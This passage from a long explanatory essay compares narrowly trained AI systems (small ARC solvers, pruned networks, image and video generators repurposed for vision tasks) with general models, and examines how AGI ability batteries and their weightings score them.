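This makes the comparison with large language models less straightforward than it appears from the scores. A language model usually infers the rule from the example pairs in its input, much as a person does. With HRM and TRM, the training procedure infers the rule, and the finished network is only what Chollet calls a skill program.

CompressARC trains a new network with only 76,000 parameters on each puzzle, using no other data. ARC Prize reports scores of about 20 to 34 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC clearly doesn't need broad training for the puzzles it solves. Part of its success comes from its design, which includes assumptions that suit small grids, but BPL also benefits from built-in assumptions, in its case about pen strokes.

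Most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were beyond these small networks, however, and large models have since pulled far ahead:

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | 76,000 | 20–34% | 4% |
| TRM (2025) | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| HRM, reported scores (2025) | 27 million | 41% | 5% |
| HRM, hidden puzzles (2025) | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) | not public | not listed | 37.6% |
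| Gemini 3 Pro with added software for revising answers (December 2025) | not public | not listed | 54% |
| Best large models, later figure | mostly not public | not listed | 70–80% |

The December 2025 scores come from the news summary *ARC Prize 2025* (2025). *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, an undated online book, is the source of the later figure and reports that the small networks still score in single digits. Repeated revision also helps large models, since the highest December score went to a system in which Gemini 3 Pro checks and improves its own answers.

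Researchers are still working on the small networks. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) tests a different kind of layer in TRM, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) appeared in November. The networks' low cost makes them attractive for puzzles of a fixed kind, but they no longer outdo the best large models on ARC.

### When narrow training is enough

Narrow training works best when the data include the simpler skills on which harder ones depend, as they did for the chess network, the ARC puzzles and the children's stories, but not for combined parity. Stockfish's values gave the chess network useful feedback on easy positions as well as hard ones. ARC puzzles come with worked examples, and software can make hundreds of altered copies of each. The children's stories contained simple sentences along with more complicated ones.

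Narrow training is also more likely to be enough when the input contains everything needed to solve the task. The best move in chess depends only on the position and the rules. Translation between two languages could also be called a single skill, but the text might include a law, a recipe or a joke, so the knowledge required has no clear boundary. This may explain why specialized translators now usually start as general-purpose language models, while many chess networks are still trained only on chess.

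Under the frequency account, a narrow dataset makes the common situations in a job easy to learn, but unusual ones are harder because they stay rare even there. A broad dataset may contain them in another form. For example, a programming model trained only on contest problems will have had few examples of the misunderstandings between people that cause faults in real software. Broad training should help with such cases to the extent that the network can transfer a skill from one setting to another, which is difficult to predict.

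*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should rely much less on very large general-purpose models. It proposes many smaller language models, each an expert in one field such as law or biochemistry, and a general-purpose model that splits up a user's question and sends the parts to the right experts. Running only the experts needed for a question would save a great deal of energy.

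They concede that a model with 3 to 32 billion parameters can learn a field's facts and vocabulary from good texts and still fail to combine ideas in new ways. They therefore propose generating training exercises from explicit descriptions of the field, such as networks of linked facts or formal proofs, so that the model learns the basic relations and how to combine them. This resembles adding the four basic tasks in the parity experiment. But someone must know what the basic parts of a field are, which is easy with rows of digits and difficult with, say, medical judgment. Broad training is a wasteful way to include those parts, but it works even when nobody can list them.

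Belova and colleagues also claim that large language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out precise concepts. The protein results don't fit this claim well, though OpenAI's models did much of that work by writing code.

### Cutting a small network out of a large one

Even if a skill needs broad training, the finished system might still be narrow. A developer could train a large network on many tasks and then prune it, which means deleting the parts that the wanted task doesn't use. Michaud and colleagues tried this. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the network's error on the wanted task, and deleted the neurons that had the smallest effect.

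Researchers first trained networks on two unrelated tasks, each combining three basic skills, and then pruned the networks to keep only one task. Performance on that task usually dropped quickly as neurons were removed. A short period of further training, too short to learn the task from scratch, could restore it, but often also brought back some of the unwanted task. The two tasks shared neurons, so it was difficult to delete one without damaging the other. The amount of overlap varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

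The researchers got better results by training the network to use fewer neurons before they pruned it. They added a penalty to the error on the wanted task:

$$R=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains all the parameters $\theta_i$ attached to one neuron. A neuron with only two parameters, 3 and 4, would add $\sqrt{9+16}=5$ to the penalty. Grouping the parameters this way pushes whole neurons toward zero instead of just weakening individual connections. In Michaud and colleagues' example, this let them delete more neurons, and brief retraining no longer restored the ability to do the unwanted task.

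They also compared ways of making small specialized networks for recognizing handwritten digits and for language. They tentatively found that pruning a broadly trained network works better than training a small network from scratch or using distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one.

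## Image and video generators that turn out to do more than generate

Someone who can draw a convincing kitchen from memory can also find the kettle in a photograph of one, judge whether it stands in front of the toaster, and notice that a chair has only three legs. Making pictures and understanding them go together so reliably in people that we infer one ability from the other. That inference is riskier for an image generator, because it is trained only to produce pictures.

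### How a diffusion generator makes a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026), in *Open Vision Banana*, use a common recent form of the training:

1. An encoder, which is a separate network, compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers.
2. The training program picks a random number $t$ between 0 and 1 and mixes each number $z$ in the grid with random noise $\epsilon$, so that $z_t=(1-t)z+t\epsilon$.
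3. The main network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and a caption, and estimates the difference $\epsilon-z$.
4. The penalty is the squared error of this estimate.

If $z$ is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $t$ is 0.25, then the mixture is 0.5 and the correct estimate is −1.2. Subtracting a quarter of −1.2 from 0.5 gives back the original 0.8. To make a new picture, software starts from pure noise, removes a little of the estimated difference, and runs the network again, often for 30 to 50 rounds. A decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels.

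Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, a well-documented early model, in 2022. Its main network has 860 million parameters and was trained on images from a filtered part of LAION-5B, a public collection of about 5.85 billion captioned images. A person who looked at one picture per second for 16 hours a day would need 48 years to see one billion pictures. The video generator Wan 2.1, from 2025, has versions with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters. Alibaba, which developed it, says the training data consisted of billions of images and videos but gives no exact count. Google publishes neither the parameter count nor the amount of training data for its image generator Nano Banana Pro.

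A network trained to estimate noise may learn something about how objects, shadows and distances relate to each other, because it will estimate the noise badly without that knowledge. It may learn this even though the training doesn't test whether it can find a particular object, such as a kettle.

### The generative AI paradox

In 2023, making and understanding seemed to come apart. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that generative models learn to produce expert-level work without needing to understand it, whereas people nearly always need a basic understanding first. If $g$ is a score for producing something in task $t$, and $u$ is a score for understanding it, the hypothesis is

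$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\;\Rightarrow\;u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large margin. The hypothesis is that when a person and a model produce equally good work, the person understands it clearly better. Suppose both write acceptable summaries 90 percent of the time, but the person picks the right summary from a list 95 percent of the time and the model only 75 percent. If $\epsilon$ is 10 points, the hypothesis holds for summaries.

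West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In one test, the model chose the right response from a list, for a task in which it could also write the response itself. In the other, it answered questions about something a model had generated.

The language tests covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets of dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension and common sense. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models beat people at writing responses but did worse than people at choosing the right response from a set of options, and on 7, both models did. Choosing became much harder when the wrong options were only subtly wrong. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the alternatives were far off topic, but only 19 percent of the time when they were close to correct. GPT-4 also made mistakes when questioned about its own writing. It wrote a story in which three friends spend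 years "sketching designs" for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one.

The evidence about humans in this comparison is weaker than it looks because the study did not measure both abilities in the same person. The human responses came from the datasets, while crowd workers made the choices. For the oral exam, West and colleagues assumed that people can answer questions about their own work.

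The picture experiments have a more serious flaw, which is that they tested other systems on pictures Midjourney had made. CLIP and OpenCLIP were tested on choosing the picture that matched a description, and BLIP-2, Bing Chat and Bard on answering questions about Midjourney's pictures. All of them did worse than people, and OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 100 to about 69 percent when the wrong pictures were similar to the right one. This shows that picture-judging systems in 2023 were weaker than people, but it doesn't show what Midjourney had learned. The study also didn't measure how well people make pictures. It assumed that the average person would do worse than Midjourney, which is probably true.

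Midjourney doesn't output words, so it could not have taken the tests in that form. Firestone's advice to fit the task to both the human and the machine suggests a better test, in which the generator responds with a picture.

### Veo 3 and tasks it was not built for

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, a video generator from Google DeepMind, where they work. They gave Veo 3 a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and it continued the picture as an eight-second video. To test whether it could find edges, for example, they instructed it to turn all edges into black outlines and let the objects fade away.

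The researchers tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks this way, with 12 attempts at each. The tasks ranged from sharpening blurred photographs to sorting numbers and showing how to roll a burrito. One set imitated the Omniglot tasks, which involve recognizing unfamiliar characters, creating variations of them and breaking them into parts. A single success in 12 counted as a sign of the ability. Veo 3 had not been adapted to any of these tasks, and removing noise was the only one that was an explicit goal of its training.

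The team measured seven tasks more carefully. These are some of the results, each for the best of ten attempts:

| Task | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | Specialized system: 0.90 |
| Outlining one to three large objects (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | Image generator Nano Banana: 0.73 |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | up to 93% | Veo 2: about chance |
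| Finding a way through a 5×5 maze | 78% | Veo 2: 14% |

A best-of-ten score can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in ten is $1-(1-p)^{10}$. A system that solved a maze only 14 percent of the time would also reach 78 percent. A user who doesn't know the answer can't pick out the correct attempt, although software can easily check a maze.

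The wording of the instruction also mattered a great deal. Outlines were better on a green background than on a white one (0.74 against 0.66), possibly because so many videos use green screens. When Veo 3 had to complete random patterns symmetrically, scores for the best and worst prompts differed by 64 percentage points. Wiedemer and colleagues cite Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, and treat their scores as a lower bound on what the model can do. That is reasonable because better prompts might raise the scores, but taking the best of ten attempts makes the scores higher than a typical attempt would earn.

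A language model may also account for some of Veo 3's success. The public version uses one to rewrite every instruction before the video generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think that this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. To rule out the same explanation for the maze, symmetry and robot navigation tasks, they gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it could not solve the tasks reliably.

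### Turning Nano Banana Pro into a vision system

Veo 3 mostly scored below specialized systems, partly because a generator that only follows prompts often gets the format wrong. It may draw an outline in slightly the wrong color or redraw the scene, which makes the output hard to score. Gabeur, Long and colleagues addressed this in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (April 2026) by training Nano Banana Pro a little further on its original training data mixed with a small share of vision tasks. They called the result Vision Banana.

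Every answer is still a picture. If the instruction is to color all skateboards pure yellow, software reads the answer by collecting the pixels that are close to yellow. Marking out objects in this way is called segmentation. The usual score divides the area where the answer and the correct region overlap by the total area that the two cover:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{overlap}}{\text{combined area}}$$

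If both regions contain 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the combined area is 120 pixels and the score is 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 100.

Distances take a cleverer code. Gabeur and colleagues turn a distance of $d$ meters into a number between 0 and 1, which with their settings is

$$f(d)=1-\left(1+\frac{d}{10}\right)^{-2}$$

This number then determines a color on a path from black to white that runs through several bright colors. An object 1 meter away gets 0.17, one at 10 meters gets 0.75, and one at 100 meters gets 0.99. Nearby distances get more of the scale because small differences matter more there. The first meter takes up 17 percent of the scale, while the step from 10 to 11 meters takes up only about 2 percent. Software can convert the color back into a distance in meters.

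The table compares Vision Banana with the best specialized systems that had not trained on the test's dataset. The distance score is the share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true value.

| Task | Vision Banana | Best specialized system | Trained on the test's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling street scenes | 69.9 | SAM 3: 65.2 | 84.2 |
| Finding an object from a description | 73.8 | SAM 3 with Gemini: 73.4 | 83.8 |
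| Finding an object from a query that needs reasoning | 79.3, with Gemini | SAM 3 with Gemini: 77.0 | 65.0 |
| Separating individual objects | 47.5, with Gemini | OWLv2: 24.6 | SAM 3 with Llama: 61.2 |
| Estimating distance, four datasets | 92.9% | Depth Anything 3: 91.8% | not listed |

Vision Banana matches or narrowly beats specialist systems at several different jobs, and it still makes pictures about as well as before. Judges preferred its new pictures to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5 percent of the time, and its edited pictures 47.8 percent of the time.

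But the largest lead in the table, for separating individual objects, is mostly due to Gemini. Many queries in this test name something that is not in the picture, and Vision Banana wasn't trained to return an empty answer. A Gemini model therefore decided first whether the object was present. The final score is roughly the product of this decision's quality and the quality of the outlines:

$$\text{score}\approx 100\times\text{presence}\times\text{outlines}$$

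Vision Banana with Gemini scored 0.84 for presence and 0.56 for outlines. DINO-X, an older specialized system working alone, scored 0.38 and 0.55. With the same help on presence, DINO-X's total would have been about 46 instead of 21, close to Vision Banana's 47.5. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that other systems would benefit from such a partner. The comparison on queries that need reasoning is fairer because SAM 3 also had help from Gemini.

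Vision Banana's errors include merging several post boxes into one object and splitting "the crowd" into individual people. Its distance estimates were good indoors but poor on the driving scenes in nuScenes, where they were close enough for 64 percent of pixels, compared with 84 percent for the specialized UniK3D. It also costs far more to run than a small specialized system.

### Before and after the extra training

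Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary understanding and that the extra training only unlocked it. One way to check this is to test generators without extra training, as Di, Wang and Xie (2026) did in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* They told each generator to paint the requested object white and everything else black, then scored all the results with the same software. The table shows the average overlap for up to 500 pictures per test.

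| System | Queries that need reasoning | Paintings | Manga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2 | 81.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 41.6 | 64.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 (20 billion parameters) | 25.2 | 49.4 | 13.0 |
| FLUX.2-dev (32 billion parameters) | 21.8 | 49.9 | 9.2 |
| Best specialized system in each test | 62.5 | 75.5 | 18.0 |

The claim largely holds up for Nano Banana Pro. Its score of 70.2 isn't strictly comparable with Vision Banana's 79.3, which was measured on the full test with Gemini's help, but Nano Banana Pro clearly had most of the ability already. It was also far better than the specialist systems on manga, which looks very different from the photographs that segmentation systems usually train on. Di and colleagues found that specialists were still more accurate and much faster on familiar kinds of pictures. One specialist processed 54 pictures a minute, compared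 with 1.2 for FLUX.2-dev.

A generator that makes good pictures can't necessarily mark objects on request. Among the other generators, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Edit did badly, and Seedream-4.5 produced no valid answers. These results may understate what the generators can do, since typical failures included redrawing the scene or ignoring the requested format.

Extra training can reveal how much of the weakness was of that kind. Jadon and colleagues trained two open generators from the FLUX.2 Klein family, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on public data. They also had a language model rewrite difficult queries in plain terms, so that "the place where piano players should sit" might become "the piano bench". For the smaller generator, this gave four scores on the test with queries that need reasoning:

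| | Original query | Rewritten query |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 18.5 | 24.1 |
| After extra training | 41.2 | 67.9 |

Rewriting alone added 5.6 points and training alone added 22.7, but together they added 49.4. The language model identifies what to look for, and the trained generator can then find it, so the score of 67.9 measures the two models' combined performance.

In street scenes, many errors came from painting the right region in the wrong color. Jadon and colleagues ran the 9-billion-parameter model 20 times with different color codes and took a vote across the results for each pixel. This raised its score from 65.6 to 73.9, above Vision Banana's 69.9. The model's parameters were unchanged, so it had evidently recognized more than a single run showed.

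Still, the training was extensive. It used 2.1 million pairs of inputs and correct answers, adjusted every parameter of the main network, and presented about 19 million examples in total, so the network could have learned a good deal that it did not know before. The same may be true of Vision Banana. Gabeur and colleagues do not give the size of its training data, and other models at Google had labeled the real photographs in it, so some of the skill may have come from those models.

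### The same approach with video

In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (July 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues turned the video generator Wan 2.1 into a vision system called GenCeption. It takes a clean video instead of noise, along with a written instruction, such as to estimate distances, and produces its answer in one pass rather than 50 successive steps.

Most of the extra training used 7,500 artificial videos, which the team made by animating 800 digital people with 200 recorded movements. Because a computer rendered the scenes, the team knew the exact distance of every pixel. Wang and colleagues then trained other kinds of video networks on the same data. The table shows the share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, averaged over three tests.

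| Starting network | Parameters | Videos in the extra training | Close enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA (predicts features of hidden video parts) | 0.6 billion | 7,500 | 52.2% |
| VideoMAE V2 (fills in hidden video parts) | 1 billion | 7,500 | 66.9% |
| Wan 2.1, small | 1.3 billion | 7,500 | 85.8% |
| Wan 2.1, large | 14 billion | 7,500 | 90.7% |
| Wan 2.1, large, with three more datasets | 14 billion | 8,080 | 93.8% |
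| VGGT-Ω (specialized system) | 1 billion | about 3 million | 95.2% |

When the team started from random parameters instead of Wan's, the network learned almost nothing from the same videos. The more of Wan's trained layers they kept, the better it did. This is the best evidence here that learning to generate provides knowledge that a vision system can use. GenCeption also handled animals after seeing only digital people in its extra training, which would be unlikely if it had learned only from that training.

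The comparison with V-JEPA and VideoMAE V2 is weaker evidence that generation is the cause, because the three networks differ in size and original training data, and only Wan had learned from captions. As with TinyStories, the small amount of training data does not include earlier training, in this case Wan's.

GenCeption did particularly well at following an object through a video from a description. On one test it scored 70.0, compared with 57.5 for SAM 3 with help from Gemini 3.5 Flash. But when one network learned all the tasks together, its distance error on a set of animated film scenes rose from 13.0 to 15.6 percent, and its estimates of the positions of people's joints became much worse, although it got better at separating people from the background.

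### Whether the generators were ever single-purpose

Nano Banana Pro, also called Gemini 3 Pro Image, is a poor example of a narrow system that turned out to be broad, because Google built it on Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model that takes in text, images and video. Vision Banana's understanding may therefore come from Gemini's earlier training rather than from learning to make pictures. Gabeur and colleagues credit image generation, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations because they had no version of the generator without that earlier training.

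Nano Banana Pro might even make good pictures because it understands them, rather than understanding them because it learned to make them. *OmniTaskonomy* (2026) notes that earlier work had shown that understanding improves generation, but it was still unclear whether generation improves understanding. The large gap between Nano Banana Pro and the open generators before extra training fits this explanation, but it could also come from a difference in size or data.

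Wan 2.1 and FLUX.2 Klein are closer to single-purpose systems, so their results are better evidence about generation. But they still depend on a text encoder, usually taken from a language model, which turns the caption into numbers. This means the generator does not have to learn from pictures alone what "behind the red car" means. In the smaller version of GenCeption, the text encoder takes up about two thirds of the memory.

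Some image generators, such as FLUX.2 Klein and Nano Banana Pro, are now built to edit pictures as well as make them. A generator that can turn a fire hydrant red without changing anything else must already locate the hydrant and its edges. Producing a segmentation mask, with the hydrant in white on a black background, is then a fairly small step, much smaller than it would be for a generator that only turns captions into pictures.

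### Mazes, charts and medical scans

In October 2025, a month after the Veo 3 study, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video generators can work something out from a picture, as opposed to recognizing what is in it. The test had 59 problems of 12 kinds, including geometry, physics, charts, counting and medical images. Six video generators made six videos for each problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4 on five criteria.

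Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, had the highest average, 1.72, and the main version of Veo 3 averaged 1.45. Sora 2's videos often looked fine but did the wrong thing, scoring 2.32 for a stable picture and only 0.59 for following the instruction.

Guo and colleagues also examined Veo 3's videos and found that it could trace short paths with few branches and fold simple shapes, but failed with long paths and complicated shapes. When asked to rotate a flat picture, it often rotated the scene in three dimensions instead. This agrees with the earlier finding that Veo 3 scored below chance on analogies involving rotation. In one manipulation task, it made a new cucumber appear rather than use the one in the scene. It also changed the contents of charts while zooming in on them and distorted organs in medical scans.

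Fifty-nine problems is a small sample, and a single AI judge may grade oddly. Even so, the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues counted one success in 12 attempts as a sign of ability and reported the best of ten attempts on most measured tasks, while Guo and colleagues averaged over every attempt. In 2025, Veo 3 could sometimes solve visual problems, but not reliably.

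A video generator can reach the right result through wrong steps. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) scored Veo 3.1 at 66 percent and Sora 2 at 70 percent when only the final frame of each video counted, but both fell below 30 percent when every step had to be right. The steps don't matter when the task is to outline a kettle, but they do in a maze, where a path that reaches the exit by passing through a wall is wrong. Training a generator to make plausible videos does little to discourage such errors.

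These reasoning tests cover models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. So far, the evidence supports a fairly wide range of visual abilities, from finding and outlining objects to judging distances and editing scenes. This is roughly G.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a set of related tasks with a common structure, since each task turns one picture or video into another. A person who draws can also do things outside this structure, such as explain why the three-legged chair will fall over and fix it. A language model can supply the explanation for a picture generator, just as one already handles difficult queries in several of these systems, but the ability then belongs to the combined system.

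## Single-purpose systems and general models scored on human ability tests

A test of one skill can't show how large a part of human ability that skill is. To describe a person's abilities, psychologists give many short tests and look at the whole set of scores. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to AI in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they specify a battery of tasks that gives a score from 0 to 100 percent.

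### Ten abilities with ten points each

The battery follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals. The theory is based on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and these into narrow ones, such as finding a path through a complicated picture.

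Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities and give each 10 percent of the total, so one percent is one point.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
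| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a draft seen the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which flat pattern cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
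| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of 5.11 and 5.9 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's, and 10 of those points came from vision and hearing. GPT-4 got no points in either area because the version that Hendrycks and colleagues scored could not take in or produce images or sound, which partly explains its low total.

The zero for long-term memory storage has a different cause. The parameters of GPT-4 and GPT-5 stay fixed after training, so each new session starts without anything from the last one, whereas a person who hears a colleague's name on Monday can use it on Tuesday. Users can work around this by pasting old material into the model's input, and software can look up facts the model would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because a strength in one area hides a weakness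 in another. A very long input can hold a whole software project, but they doubt this will work for weeks of accumulated experience.

The battery's percentage scores look more exact than they are. The battery is a list of tasks, not a fixed set of questions, and people grade the results by hand, so two graders may reach different totals. A score of 100 means mastering all the tested abilities, including calculus, which many well-educated adults have not mastered. One visual task is to generate a short video of somebody typing, which no person can do without equipment.

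### What a perfect specialist would score

Hendrycks and colleagues did not score any single-purpose systems, but their published weights give an upper limit on the scores of several. Generating images and short videos is worth 3 of the 10 points for visual processing. The quality of a synthetic voice is worth 3 of the 10 points for auditory processing, and transcribing speech is worth 4.

A perfect image generator would therefore score at most 3 percent, and less if it couldn't also make videos. A perfect synthetic voice would also score at most 3 percent, and only if it could hold a conversation without awkward pauses, which a program that reads text aloud can't do. A perfect transcriber would score 4 percent. A chess network would score zero, because it accepts only chess positions as input and none of the listed abilities includes playing chess. Microsoft's 2018 translation system would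 also score zero, because the battery is in English and has no translation task.

A system that combined a perfect image generator, voice generator and transcriber would score 10 percent. The tests with mazes and outlined objects showed that some image generators can do more than generate images, so a broad one might earn a few of the other visual points. Even if it could answer every visual question by making a picture, it would score no more than 10 percent.

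The equal weights are a choice, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, so it is worth checking how much depends on them. If $w_i$ is the weight of ability $i$, with all ten weights adding up to 100, and $s_i$ is the share of that ability's points that a system earns, the total is

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}w_i\,s_i$$

The table shows the results of four other ways of scoring. The second row gives equal weight to each of the 47 narrower abilities for which Hendrycks and colleagues list separate points. The third adds physical skill as an eleventh ability and assumes every system in the table scores zero on it. The fourth gives visual processing half of the total and divides the rest equally among the other nine abilities.

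| Scoring | Image generator | Voice | Transcriber | Chess network | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 27 | 57 |
| 47 narrower abilities, equal weights | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 27 | 54 |
| Physical skill added | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0 | 25 | 52 |
| Visual processing counts for half | 15 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0 | 15 | 49 |
| Penalty for uneven scores | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 15 | 49 |

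The image generator ties with GPT-4 only when visual processing makes up half of the total score. GPT-4 scored zero on visual processing and averaged 30 percent on the other nine abilities, while the generator scores 30 percent on visual processing and zero on the rest. No weighting of the ten abilities would put the generator ahead of GPT-5, which scored 40 percent on visual processing. The voice and the transcriber can't score higher than GPT-5 either, because it has 60 percent of the auditory points.

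Changing the weights within an ability could reverse the order. If the whole score depended on generating images and videos, the perfect generator would get 100 percent and GPT-5 would get 67 percent, but the test would again cover only one skill.

The last row addresses a weakness of adding points, which is that a strength can make up for any gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 percent overall and nothing for memory storage would still be severely limited, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. One can also build a penalty for gaps into the total by averaging the square roots of the ten shares and squaring the result:

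$$\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sqrt{s_i}\right)^2\times 100$$

A system with 50 percent in every ability still gets 50, but a system with points in only one ability falls to a tenth of its former score, so the image generator drops from 3 percent to 0.3. A stricter method would multiply the ten shares and take the tenth root. GPT-5 would then get zero because it has a zero in memory, the same score as a chess network. That seems too harsh for comparing breadth, though it might suit a job in which every ability is essential.

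### Newer models

No model after GPT-5 has a published score on this battery. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the battery still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 would do better when it runs as an agent, especially on memory, but gives no number.

Other tests give some idea of where newer models have improved. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) looked for tests related to the points GPT-5 lost on the battery, which Khoja had worked on. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent, up from 43.8 for GPT-4o a year earlier, while people averaged 88.9. On a test of keeping track of positions in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 59.7, still below the human average. The best models at the time were barely better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible.

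Khoja and Hiscott suspect that GPT-5's remaining trouble with visual puzzles came more from seeing than from reasoning. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given written descriptions of the puzzles instead of pictures. The models' scores dropped sharply when an engineer enlarged puzzles from the ARC-AGI set without changing their logic, though a person would barely notice the difference.

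A year later, models do very well on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set from the same series. The player has to work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 0 out of 1 point for a similar ability, inferring a hidden rule from feedback. GPT-6 Astra would probably get that point.

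Its overall score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The parameters were the same in both runs, so the difference came from what the model retained from its earlier steps.

Software can save a model's notes and put them back into its input, which bears on the zero for memory storage. A chatbot with such notes could pass some of the battery's memory tasks, such as recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day. It isn't clear whether it should get the points, because Hendrycks and colleagues grade systems by whether they can do the tasks but also warn against mistaking workarounds for the ability itself. People use notebooks too, but someone who had to reread one every morning to recognize their colleagues would have a serious memory problem. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI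 Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, says GPT-6 Astra can learn within a session but can't keep what it learned once the run ends.

Khoja and Hiscott thought that memory needed a breakthrough and that ordinary engineering would probably close the other gaps. Khoja put the chance that a public model would score above 95 percent at 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

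### Why one score predicts others in people

An employer who gives applicants a short reasoning test is counting on the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and it holds even when the tests seem to have little in common. A simple model of it gives each person a general ability $g$ and splits the score on test $i$ into a part that depends on $g$ and a part that doesn't:

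$$x_i=\lambda_i\,g+e_i$$

All scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number $\lambda_i$ is how strongly test $i$ depends on general ability, and $e_i$ is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is $\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 0.7, the correlation is 0.49. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the first test, at about the 98th percentile, would then be expected to score 0.98 standard deviations above average on the second, at about the 84th percentile. The first score is therefore useful for predicting the second, but the actual result could be quite different.

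Psychologists disagree about what $g$ represents. Charles Spearman, who discovered the pattern, thought it was a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small mental processes and any two tests shared some of them. Either way, the prediction works because human brains are built alike, and people use the same attention, memory and eyesight for many different tasks.

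A chess network has no such shared equipment. If ten single-purpose systems were each perfect at a different one of the ten abilities and unable to do the rest, the correlation between any two abilities across the systems would be −1/9, or about −0.11. A perfect score on one test would then be evidence that the system would fail the others.

General-purpose models fall between these cases. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the Wechsler scale, a standard intelligence test for adults. Two clinical psychologists graded the answers. The test has norms from a large population sample, so the researchers could convert each score into a percentile among people aged 25 to 29.

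| Part of the test | Example | Typical result for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Explain how a kite and an airplane are alike | 98th percentile or higher |
| Working memory | Repeat a string of digits backward | 99.5th percentile or higher |
| Perceptual reasoning | Choose the piece that completes a visual pattern | 0.1st to 10th percentile |

The smallest models did worse on the first two parts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest verbal score, 145, three standard deviations above the human average of 100. It also had the highest score of the models on visual reasoning, at the 10th percentile. A psychologist who saw such a gap in a person would suspect damage to the brain or the eyes.

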